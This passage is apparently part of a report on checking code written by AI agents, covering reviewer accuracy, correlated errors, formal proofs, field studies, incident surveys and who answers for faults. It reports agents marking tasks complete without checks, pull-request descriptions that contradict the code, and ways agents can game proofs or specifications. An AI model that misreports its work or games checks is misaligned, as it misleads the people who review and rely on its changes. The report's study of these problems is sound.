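The suspicious reviewer catches far more faults, but nine out of ten of its warnings are wrong. If people have to investigate each one, they will soon start dismissing them, and some of the 425 real faults will go through anyway. If another agent investigates, the false alarms only add expense and delay, and the suspicious reviewer may be the better choice. If a vendor advertises only the share of faults its reviewer catches, buyers still need to know how many of its warnings are wrong.

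### Review by a person

Human approval means that someone with the authority to accept a change did so. It doesn't establish that the person would have noticed a fault, and experiments on whether reviewers notice faults have had mixed results.

Maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, often reject code that passes the tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by AI agents, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed, after adjusting for inconsistency in their own decisions. Sometimes they objected to the style, but in other cases the change broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

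The adjustment matters because the same maintainers would have merged only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. Standards may have changed since then, and the maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks. Even so, one maintainer's refusal is a noisy sign that a change is bad. The agents had only one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and the models dated from 2024 and 2025.

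Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' judgement into a benchmark. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that models can now write correct code, so the harder question is whether they write good code. Cognition released the second version in October (*FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026). More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They wrote down in advance what would make a change fit to merge.

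Some of those criteria are blocking, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. The others add to the score according to their weight. The criteria also cover things that a competent colleague would do without being told. For example, if a bug report describes a fault in one part of the code and a related part has the same fault, a thorough agent fixes both. On the rate-limit ticket, one such criterion might be that customers can't avoid the limit by placing orders through a second address for bulk orders.

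At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Grok 4.7 28.6%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero and the rest earn partial or full marks, so at least 49.1% of changes must pass every blocking criterion. If the passing changes earned 80% of the marks on average, about 61% of all changes would have passed.

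The choice of criteria also affects how models rank. The model SWE-2 came third of eight on the previous version with 50.0%, but sixth on the new one with 23.9%. The new tasks are larger, come from more projects and have 43% more blocking criteria. A company that picks a model by its benchmark score should check that the benchmark's criteria match what its own reviewers care about.

Building the benchmark also revealed problems with human review. In 80% of tasks, the developers' reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and Cognition says its reviews often found subtle faults in solutions taken from the projects. In one case, an agent found a security vulnerability in code the project had already accepted. Cognition doesn't report how many false alarms its auditing agents raised.

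All of these people had time to work carefully. The maintainers were paid by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, and Cognition's developers had a working week for each task. An approver who spends 15 minutes on each of a factory's 40 daily changes needs 10 hours a day. The results above are therefore closer to the best human review can do than to what a tired approver will manage at the end of a long queue.

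A company could test its reviewers by adding changes with known faults to the review queue at different times of day, as long as a later check stops those changes from reaching customers. It would learn how many faults reviewers miss and how quickly that number grows with their workload.

### When two checks miss the same fault

Companies usually combine several checks and hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the misses tend to coincide, the share is higher. With p as each reviewer's miss rate and ρ as the correlation between their misses:

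P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

At a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. For a factory with 500 faulty changes a year, the difference is considerable:

| Correlation between misses | Share missed by both | Faulty changes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | about 16 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | about 28 |
| 1 | 10% | 50 |

A second reviewer would catch 90% of the faults the first missed if their errors were independent, but only 45% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

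SWE-bench Verified suggests that human reviewers also tend to miss the same flaws as each other. To build it, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. The later audit found flaws in about 82 of these. If one expert's objection was enough to exclude a problem, and each expert independently missed 20% of the flawed ones, all three would miss only 0.8%. For 82 to get through at that rate, the experts would have had to review about 10,000 flawed problems, far more than the 1,699 problems they reviewed in total.

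If the experts' misses were independent, each expert must have missed at least 40% of flaws, even if all 1,199 excluded problems were flawed. It seems more likely that some flaws were hard for anyone to see. The later engineers may also have applied a stricter standard, since they were reviewing problems that a strong model had failed to solve.

Software engineers had this problem long before language models. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to one specification and ran each on a million inputs. The programs rarely failed, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Different programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

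Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 of them. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but the most accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

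Buying the reviewing model from a second company should therefore help, though less than a buyer might hope, and perhaps even less as models improve. The 60% comes mostly from exam-style questions, so it can't serve as the correlation between code reviewers in the formula above. A company can estimate that correlation for its own reviewers by planting faults and recording which ones each reviewer misses.

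New instructions can direct a reviewer's attention, for example to what happens when two requests arrive at once, but they can't supply a fact the reviewer lacks. Two models that read the same diff for the rate limit will both miss the four-server fault if nothing they read mentions four servers. A single model that also reads the production settings has a better chance of catching it.

Dai and colleagues' results support this. Comparing a record with an independent log exposed nearly every alteration, while readers who saw only the record did far worse. The two methods were tested on different sets of runs, but the gap is so large that adding new information seems more useful than adding another reader. In code review, that information could be the results of a load test, the production configuration or a list of every program that calls the changed code.

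The order in which reviewers see information also matters. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had its engineers form their own judgement from the description, tests and reference solution before they saw the automatic analysis. A company could do the same by hiding the AI review until the human reviewer has written a first opinion. This would slow reviewers down, so it probably makes sense only for high-risk changes.

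### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover cases that no tester or reviewer thought of. Someone writes a specification in a formal language, stating exactly what the program must do. An agent or a person then writes a proof that the code meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

A proof could show that no client can place more than B + rt orders in any t seconds. A client can spend only the tokens in its bucket at the start, at most B, and those added during the t seconds, at most rt. This argument covers every possible sequence of requests, while a test tries only a few. Attempting the proof would also expose the wrong refill rate, because the limit for r = 1 doesn't hold for code that adds 10 tokens a second.

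However, a program that rejects every order also meets this specification, because it accepts zero orders and zero is never more than B + rt. Like StrongDM's "return true", the program passes the check without doing the job, even though the proof is valid. The specification needs a second clause requiring the service to accept an order whenever the client's bucket holds a token.

Even then, the four-server fault remains. Each server's bucket satisfies both clauses, so the proof is valid, but a client can still exceed the limit by spreading requests across the servers. The checker cannot detect this because it only compares the code with the specification, which describes a single bucket rather than the per-client limit the company wanted.

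A proof also depends on assumptions, such as that the server's clock is accurate and that the compiler translates the code correctly. Some proof languages let an author assume a statement without proving it, which is useful in a draft but would let an agent skip the hard part. A gate should list every assumption behind a finished proof and reject any that the company hasn't approved. The specification needs the same protection from an agent's edits as an acceptance test does.

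Agents have become much better at writing proofs. In 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding*, by Bursuc and colleagues, asked models to write code from formal specifications and prove that the code met them. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but on only 27% in Lean, where the author supplies more of the steps. Those figures are now out of date. In prerelease tests in 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

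For ordinary software, deciding what to prove is now probably harder than proving it. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agree about what it means. But an online order service has to meet thousands of expectations that nobody has written down, and it depends on databases, networks and outside services that mostly lack formal specifications. Proofs would be most useful to a company for small parts with exact rules, such as who may read a file or whether a ledger balances.

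Proofs are also useful for replacing old code. An agent could prove that a faster version of a function always returns the same result as the old one. The old function then serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one, but the new function will repeat any mistakes in the old one.

### Code that has to last

Benchmarks grade a change and then discard it, but real code may stay in use for ten years while other people and agents build on it. FrontierCode comes closest to measuring how easy a change is to maintain, because its criteria reward changes that reuse existing parts and follow a project's conventions. Those criteria reflect what experienced developers expect to make maintenance easier, and nobody checks a year later whether the highest-scoring changes were in fact easier to modify.

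The tasks also start from a fixed copy of the code, with one change at a time. A factory that merges 40 changes in a day creates 780 pairs of changes. If one pair in 1,000 interacts badly, the factory gets about four such faults in a working week, even if every change passed its own checks. Retesting each change on top of the others catches some of these faults, provided the tests cover the behaviour where the changes interact, but it would not have caught the architectural damage to Basecamp 5.

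Tests can also miss defects because test environments differ from production. Microsoft's hidden defect needed three conditions at once, so a test suite that reproduces only two of them passes every time.

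## Field measurements and surveys: what happens in working repositories

Experiments use planted faults and prepared tasks, so researchers have to study working repositories to learn how often agents skip their checks in everyday work, or how often a merged change later needs repair. These studies range from one developer's sessions to hundreds of thousands of pull requests. Vendors have also analysed their customers' data and polled managers.

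### One developer's sessions at Intel

Khan and Kumar K S ran Soei on the 45 sessions that Khan had held with GitHub Copilot's agent between April and October 2026. The sessions were real work, including web portals, data pipelines and code for testing new chips. They divided the sessions into 2,336 episodes, each lasting from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 of these episodes.

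For each of these episodes, a program searched for a check after the last edit. It counted almost anything that might reveal a fault, from a full test run to opening the changed page in a browser. The first version did not recognize builds or improvised test scripts, and it labelled 42.1% of the episodes unverified. Khan audited random samples of 30 episodes, corrected the rules and ran them again. By the fourth version, the figure had fallen to 25.1%.

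In the last audits, 25 of 30 "unverified" labels and 29 of 30 "verified" labels were right. The corrected estimate therefore keeps 83.3% of the first group and adds the 3.3% of the second group that the program had wrongly passed:

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234

About 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended without any check after the last edit, with a 95% interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. The interval is wide because the audits were small. It accounts only for labeling errors, so it does not predict the rate for another developer.

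The agents' to-do lists look worse, since 57.8% of the tasks they marked complete after editing had no check between the edit and the mark. Timing may explain part of the difference, because an agent that marks five tasks complete and then tests them together has five unchecked tasks but one verified episode. Both figures also have errors in opposite directions. The program counts a failed test as a check, which makes the agents look more careful than they were, but it misses anything Khan tested by hand outside the session.

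Formal tests made up 4.5% of the 3,697 checks. More often, the agent ran the program it had just changed (40.3%) or looked at the result in a browser (20.5%). A gate that accepts only test reports would have excluded most of these checks. That may be the right policy, because running a script once tests only one case and usually leaves nothing for an auditor to repeat.

Of 3,548 edits that the agents requested, 40 never succeeded. If a log recorded edits when the agent requested them, about one in 90 of its entries would describe an edit that never happened. The count of 1,326 suspicious records also overstates the number of secrets in the sessions. Khan and Kumar K S found 208 strings that closely matched the format of a real access token, but only five distinct tokens. A company could easily revoke five tokens but would need longer to find every copy in its logs.

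Sessions often built on much earlier work. When one session read a file that another had written, the median gap between the write and the read was 8.8 days. If the company had deleted its logs after a week, it would have lost the record of how the file was produced in more than half of these cases.

Khan supplied the data, helped design the system and audited the labels, and all the data come from one developer using one product. Khan and Kumar K S call the study a pilot and do not offer its rates as estimates for the industry. A person also received the work at the end of every episode and could still test it. A factory without that person might do worse, or it might do better if its merge gate required a fresh test.

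### A system built almost without reading the code

Davis, Amusuo and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment*, describe a larger project in which people read even less of the code. One of them, a software engineering professor, spent 12 weeks building a system that makes lecture slides and other documents accessible to people with disabilities. Claude wrote the code, and he inspected almost none of it. The project has 18,662 commits, or about 220 a day. Reviewing each one for two minutes would have taken him more than seven hours a day.

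He focused on failures instead. For each one, he decided whether it was an isolated mistake or a sign that the project lacked a rule. If a failure recurred, he either added a check to detect it or changed the design so that agents could no longer cause it. Davis and colleagues call this "governance conversion". They argue that companies cannot write all the necessary controls in advance, because some needs become visible only after agents make plausible mistakes.

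Their clearest example concerns the boundaries between parts of the system. The professor first had agents check whether new code respected these boundaries. The codebase soon became too large for one agent to read at once, so he divided it into zones. The audits were still expensive and inconsistent, and the structure kept drifting. He then created a catalogue listing each zone's folders, boundary type and applicable checks. Ordinary programs could read the catalogue and enforce the rules, and they replaced the agents zone by zone.

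A catalogue like this might have protected Basecamp 5's architecture, but someone at 37signals would first have had to write down conventions that its programmers carried in their heads.

By the end, the project had 420,000 lines of production code and 1.16 million lines of supporting material:

| Supporting material | Lines |
|---|---|
| Tests and other checks that run the code | 405,000 |
| Documentation for the agents | 247,000 |
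| Checks that examine code without running it | 238,000 |
| Tooling | 162,000 |
| Infrastructure for running agents | 110,000 |

The support was therefore about 2.75 times the size of the product. It also needs maintenance, and a mistake in a check could let through the fault that check was meant to stop.

The case shows that one expert can build and deploy a substantial system this way for about $60,000, most of it his salary. It provides much less evidence that the system is good, because Davis and colleagues report no defect rate and no comparison with a project whose engineers read the code. Their method accepted any change that produced no sign of failure, so a fault with no visible symptoms would have stayed in the system. Some users found documents that passed the automatic accessibility checks but had lost part of their meaning.

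The professor also had 16 years of experience and could change any rule. In a large company, an engineer who notices a recurring fault may have authority only to patch it locally. The professor reused his controls in two smaller projects and progressed faster at first, though new kinds of failure still appeared. Davis and colleagues present their account as a theory for others to test. For example, they predict that as agents work faster, more defects will escape from teams that rely on review but not from teams that rely on automatic controls.

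### Twill's growing guardrails

Data from Twill, a company with two engineers, provides a rough check on part of this theory. Twill's agents write most of the code, and automatic checks determine what merges. *Is the software factory working?* (Cate, 2026) classifies six months of the company's merged pull requests. Guardrails, meaning the rules and checks that constrain later work, grew from 12% of changes to 36%, while features fell from 66% to 16%.

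Features grew in number even as their share of changes fell from 66% to 16%, because the total number of changes grew 24-fold. For every 100 changes at the start, there were 2,400 at the end, so features rose from 66 to 384 and guardrails from 12 to 864. The 36% share for guardrails at the end depends on how the changes are sorted. A simpler method based on titles gave 22% for September.

Twill's testing rule is an example of how guardrails develop. The agents' instructions required tests for every change from the first day, but agents did not reliably comply until Twill made test coverage a condition of merging. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, and even poor tests can achieve high coverage, so Twill now also requires mutation testing.

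Twill released about 10 hotfixes (urgent same-day repairs) in August and one in September. Cate partly credits the guardrails. That is plausible, but around half of August's hotfixes came in the week of a launch, and one good month is not much evidence. Over the same period, the median time that a pull request stayed open rose from 1.2 hours to 3.5. Some of the delay came from queues and some from database changes, which get more human review. Cate accepts the delay because an incident is an extreme burden on a team of two, and expects to rethink the system if even one or two more developers join.

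### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

Larger studies mostly draw on AIDev, a collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. It contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). Researchers gathered the data in 2025, so the agents ran on older models than companies use now.

Maintainers accept agents' pull requests less often than people's. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study that found this for Claude Code even when comparing agent and human work from the same developers and projects. *VeeReview* cites another study, in which projects rejected 46.4% of the fixes agents proposed.

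Projects often reject agents' pull requests for reasons that have little to do with the code. Peralta and colleagues, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejected pull requests. Projects also close duplicates and abandon requests that nobody gets round to. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an inspection of 717 closed requests in which a third of the rejections had no visible reason.

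Merging also depends on more than the code. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes had the most influence on merging, for both agents and people. Failed automatic checks had a surprisingly small effect. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that each additional failure lowers the odds of a merge by about 15%, so a pull request with a 75% chance of merging would still have a 72% chance after one more. Many of these projects apparently treat such checks as advice, but a factory would need to block merging until they pass.

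Some agents also describe their changes wrongly. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) identified 406 pull requests whose descriptions seriously disagreed with their code. Projects merged 28% of these, compared with 80% of the others, and took an average of 55.8 hours to merge them, compared with 16. The extra time does not seem to reflect closer scrutiny, since the misdescribed requests received slightly fewer reviews. These errors are particularly dangerous for anyone who merges changes based on an agent's summary, as Hansson often does.

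Estimates of how many agent changes skip review differ widely. Duma and colleagues, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, when the share for people's pull requests was 14%.

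The two results cover different periods and use different methods. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* calculates a rate for each repository before combining the rates, so that a few huge projects do not dominate. Bots review agents' pull requests more often than people's, so a pull request can count as reviewed even if no human has read it. A company that reports its own review rate should say whether it counted reviews by bots, by humans or both. In every month of that study, agents' pull requests merged faster than people's, possibly because they were simpler or because reviewers looked less closely.

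### Repairs after the merge

Merged code can still be poor. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used SonarQube to compare the code before and after 1,210 bug fixes by agents. Most of the new problems were "code smells", signs of poor structure that can make later work harder. Bugs were less common but often severe. Some agents seemed to cause more problems than others, but the differences mostly disappeared after the researchers allowed for the size of the changes.

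*Who Finishes the Job?* measured repairs more directly. Within 30 days, 4.5% of agents' merged changes needed a confirmed follow-up fix, 1.62 times the rate for people's changes. At that rate, a factory that merges 10,000 changes a year would need about 450 early repairs if agents made the changes, compared with 280 if people did. The extra work is noticeable but far from a collapse in quality. However, 30 days is too short to reveal a fault like Microsoft's dormant July defect.

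*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found no such excess at one company. Its researchers suspected that lenient review was letting faulty AI code through, so they checked how often an author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes. But the same authors also opened new features 4.8 points more often, which a faulty change should not cause. The authors were busier in general, and the remaining excess of fixes was small enough to be due to chance. The test is rather imprecise because the researchers could not tell whether a fix touched the same files as the original change.

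*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) avoids using reversals as a main outcome, although they would be simpler to count, because teams also undo changes when they redesign something. Reversal counts can also miss faults, since a developer may fix bad code with a new commit instead of reverting the original. Meta's and Vercel's low reversal rates for automatically merged changes are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

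### Telemetry from Faros

Companies know about outages that public repositories don't record. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, analysed two years of activity by 22,000 developers. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two of highest. Pull requests merged without any review, human or AI, rose by 31.3%.

This is a relative increase, and Faros does not give the starting level. If 10% of merges had gone unreviewed before, the new share would be about 13%. If Faros counted the number of unreviewed merges rather than their share of all merges, part of the increase reflects more merging, because each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests.

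The best-known figure is a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request. It is hard to square with the rest of the data. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%. With 16.2% more pull requests, incidents per request should have risen by only about 36%:

1.579 ÷ 1.162 ≈ 1.36

All three figures could describe the same teams only if the number of developers had fallen by about 60%. More likely, they describe different groups, since not every company supplied data on every measure. Percentage changes can also be very large when a team starts with very few incidents, although Faros says it removed outliers.

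Faros published only measures with a statistically significant relationship to AI use, so readers do not see the measures that lacked one. Teams also tended to use more AI as time passed, so anything else that changed over those two years could have contributed to the incidents. Agents working on their own opened less than 1% of the pull requests, so the data are mostly about developers using assistants, and applying them to software factories requires extrapolation.

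### What managers report

New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) found that 94% of survey respondents rate AI code above human code at review. However, 78% have seen production incidents increase, and 62% said their teams often ship AI code without checking every line.

In a poll for the debugging company Undo, 81% of respondents had an incident linked to AI coding tools within six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers the same poll, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence. There are two other surveys, Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* and one by CloudBees, described in Digital IT News' *State of Code Abundance 2026 Released by CloudBees*.

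| Sponsor | What it sells | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Relic | Monitoring software | 200 US technology managers and executives, all with a say in buying software | 78% report more production incidents |
| Undo | Debugging tools | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies | 81% had an AI-linked incident in six months |
| Qodo | AI code review | 500 US engineers and engineering leaders | 89% have had an AI-related incident |
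| CloudBees | Software-delivery tools | More than 200 technology leaders | 81% report production failures tied to AI code |

Each sponsor sells something that a worried manager might buy. Outside research firms ran at least three of the polls, which helps with sampling, but the sponsors still have an interest in what is asked and emphasized. New Relic, for example, sells monitoring software and concludes that companies need better monitoring.

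The surveys' questions are a bigger problem than their sponsors, because almost any large company will have had at least one incident involving AI code, even if that code is no worse than the rest. Suppose AI wrote half of a company's code, and the company had 10 incidents in six months, each caused by a single change. If AI code is as reliable as human code, the chance that at least one incident involves it is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. A result of 81% or 89% therefore can't show that AI code fails more often.

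New Relic's 78% figure has a different weakness. It concerns the number of production incidents over the past year, which could rise simply because companies released more software. New Relic attributes the incidents to AI code, but a manager's belief about the cause is weak evidence unless somebody has traced the incidents to particular changes. Without provenance records, many managers must be relying on memory or a general impression.

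The same caution applies to Undo's finding that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineers fully understand it. Managers can estimate this share in good faith, but nobody has a way to measure it. Managers are more reliable sources on things they decide themselves. New Relic found that 88% of organizations officially allow "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and let AI write the software, for production systems. This is useful evidence about company policy, at least among software buyers.

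### From a review to a later failure

Both the repository studies and the surveys show that a change can look acceptable when it merges and still need repair. They differ on how much worse AI code is. *Who Finishes the Job?* found 1.62 times as many follow-up fixes for AI changes as for human ones, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found no clear excess, while Faros reports more than three times as many incidents per pull request. Follow-up fixes and incidents are different measures, but the repository studies deserve more weight here because they compare AI and human changes directly.

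None of these sources shows whether better review would have prevented the later failures. The blogger paddo points out in *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026) that neither Faros nor New Relic links reviewed changes to their later outcomes. *VeeReview* classifies the evidence that accompanies a pull request but does not relate it to the review's outcome. *AIDev* (2026) lists as an open question which agent changes reach production and survive without a revert or hotfix.

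*Who Finishes the Job?* found that changes that later needed a fix looked much the same at the time of the merge as those that didn't. This suggests that the usual signals, such as the amount of discussion, are poor predictors of faults. It doesn't show that review is useless, because careful companies review riskier changes more, which could hide the benefit.

Raw failure rates can be misleading about the effect of review. In an invented example, a factory sends its 1,000 riskiest changes to a human reviewer and merges 9,000 routine ones automatically. Review lowers the failure rate of the risky changes from 10% to 6%, while 1% of the routine changes fail. Reviewed changes therefore fail six times as often as unreviewed ones, even though review prevented 40 failures.

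To separate the effect of review from the risk of the change, researchers would need to compare similar changes that were reviewed differently and track whether each one caused an incident. Public repositories contain the reviews but rarely record the outages. Companies have records of both but have mostly published only totals.

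## Legal and ethical arguments: who answers for a change no person wrote

With better data, companies could learn which reviews prevent failures, but someone would still have to answer for the failures that remain. Suppose the agent that writes the rate limit identifies clients by network address instead of by account. A retail chain's 200 shops each have their own account but all connect through one address, so they share a single limit. For a whole trading day, the service refuses orders it should accept.

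Answering for a change like this can mean being accountable inside the company, legally liable or morally to blame. Whoever is accountable inside the company has to explain the change, get it repaired and fix whatever let it through. Legal liability is a duty to compensate the people harmed, and even a company that was not careless can be liable. Moral blame is a judgement that a person acted badly, which normally requires that they could have known better and acted differently. The head of the platform team may therefore have to explain the refused orders, and the company may have to pay compensation for them, even if nobody deserves blame.

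An agent can't answer for a change it makes, since it has no money and no job to lose. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it gave a passenger. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause.

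### Control, knowledge and repair

A person is a good candidate to answer for a change if they could control it, could have known about the danger and can repair the harm. The people and companies around the rate limit differ a lot on all three counts:

| Candidate | Control | Knowledge | Ability to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, who set the task | Wrote the goal, the limits and the acceptance checks | Knows what she wanted, but not everything the agent did | Can correct the ticket |
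| The colleague who approved | Can refuse this one change | Knows what the diff and the evidence show in the time available | Can ask for a rollback |
| The owner of the pipeline | Chooses the model, permissions, gates and number of reviewers | Sees failures across many changes | Can stop the pipeline and change its rules |
| The company and its officers | Set budgets, staffing and targets | Depend on what others report | Can compensate customers |
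| The supplier of the model | Trains and replaces the model | Knows its general weaknesses, but not the order service | Can improve the model for every customer |

Ada should answer for the failure if the request in the ticket was wrong. The approver should answer for faults that a careful reader would have found in the time available. But the pipeline's owner is the best person to hold responsible for most failures, and certainly for repeated ones, because only the owner can see a pattern and change the gates. The owner field in a signed record should therefore name someone with the authority to stop the pipeline, since anyone else would take the blame without being able to act.

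Compensation should come from the company, which profits from the factory, decides how fast it runs and can spread the cost of a mistake over all its sales. Similarly, courts make employers liable for most harm that employees carelessly cause at work. Officers are seldom personally liable to customers. In Delaware, whose law governs many large US companies, shareholders can sue officers over failures of oversight, but they have to prove bad faith, which a poor decision to cut reviewers would not usually show.

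The supplier is hard to blame for this fault because it could not have known that 200 shops share an address. The case against it would be stronger if it had replaced the model without notice or hidden a known defect.

### The Linux kernel's rule

The best-known rule on this subject comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* puts it in capitals: "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags." A Signed-off-by tag is a line with the contributor's name at the end of a change. It certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's license. Only a human can legally certify this, according to the documentation, and the human who submits the change has four duties:

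- to review all the AI-generated code
- to make sure that it complies with the licensing requirements
- to add their own Signed-off-by tag
- to take full responsibility for the contribution

An assistant that hunts for bugs must try to reproduce any nontrivial bug, write and test a fix, and report what it could not do. It must leave the result to a person and never send anything itself. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* adds that contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review.

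The rule grew out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers, where human accountability was non-negotiable, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Other projects are stricter. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and the operating system NetBSD requires its core developers to approve them in writing.

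"Full responsibility" here means responsibility to the project. The kernel's license disclaims all warranties, so a hospital whose servers crash has no claim under it against the person who signed. The certificate covers the right to submit code, not whether the code works. The rule therefore makes clear who must explain and repair a change, but it does not change legal liability.

Linux kernel contributors originally also had to add an Assisted-by tag with the name of the tool and the version of the model. Borisov (2026), in *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*, reports that only about 10% of 18,533 commits for Linux 7.3 carried the tag, though developers are believed to use AI far more widely. Many contributors had not heard of the requirement, and others ignored it. The rule no longer includes the tag. Dropping it was reasonable for the kernel, where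 a named person answers for the code whatever tools they used. A company still needs to know which model wrote what, in case a model or tool turns out to be compromised, so its harness should record this instead of developers having to declare it.

The duty to review has the same weakness as the tag, because nobody can check whether a contributor did it. Reviewing also takes time. If about 2,000 people contributed, as in a typical kernel release, the 18,533 commits would average roughly nine per person over about two months. A factory that makes 40 changes a day would need 20 hours of review daily at half an hour per change, so three people would have to do almost nothing else.

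The Linux kernel's latest merge window, the period when new work enters a release, was the busiest ever, with 19,671 commits, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). The project now runs several AI models over each patch, according to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026). Those models help reviewers, but the person who signs a patch is still responsible for it.

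A factory could adopt the kernel's rule honestly by slowing down until people can read every change. More practically, people would sign only the changes they have read, and the pipeline's owner would sign and answer for the policy that lets low-risk changes merge unread. Signing 40 unread changes a day would be worse than either, because it would add 40 false statements about review to the record each day.

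### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how such a signer can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it.

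One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft that automation normally flew. They made serious mistakes, which became the focus of much of the public discussion. Elish argues that the automation had also left pilots with less practice at flying by hand and had returned control to them at the worst moment.

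An approver in a software factory can end up in much the same position. The agents do the routine work, so the approver gets less and less practice at reading code, yet the approver's name is on the change when one of the day's 40 contains a fault. Amazon reportedly required senior engineers to sign off on their junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes, though the company denied it. Such a rule would carry this risk if the seniors got no extra time for the reviews.

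But a person near the machine can also deserve some of the blame. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a video on her phone, and they also criticized Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge the company. Elish's idea explains why it seems wrong that the driver alone faced charges, even though she was partly to blame.

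For the rate limit, a fair test is whether a careful engineer with the same information and time would have caught the fault. A company could apply this test by giving the change to a few other engineers under the same conditions, mixed in with other changes so that they don't know what to look for. If most of them also miss the fault, blaming the approver is unfair and won't prevent the next fault. To recreate those conditions, the company would need to have recorded what the approver saw and how many other changes were waiting.

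### Responsibility gaps

Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be harm for which no one is to blame. His reasoning was that the makers of a learning machine can't fully predict what it will do and its operators can't fully control it, while we blame people only for what they could foresee and control. The machine can't be blamed instead, because it is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.

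The four-server fault looks like a candidate because Ada didn't foresee it, the approver couldn't see it in the diff, and the supplier didn't know the order service existed.

One reply is that somebody decided to run the factory. The company may not have been able to predict this fault, but it could easily predict that there would be some, and it chose how many checks to pay for. Its managers can deserve blame for that choice. This argument applies to a reckless company, but it leaves nobody to blame when a careful company has a failure that its precautions could not reasonably have prevented.

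In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that even this is a gap. He points out that holding people responsible includes asking them to explain themselves and to change what they do, as well as blaming them. We can ask this of a company's staff even if they could not have predicted the harm.

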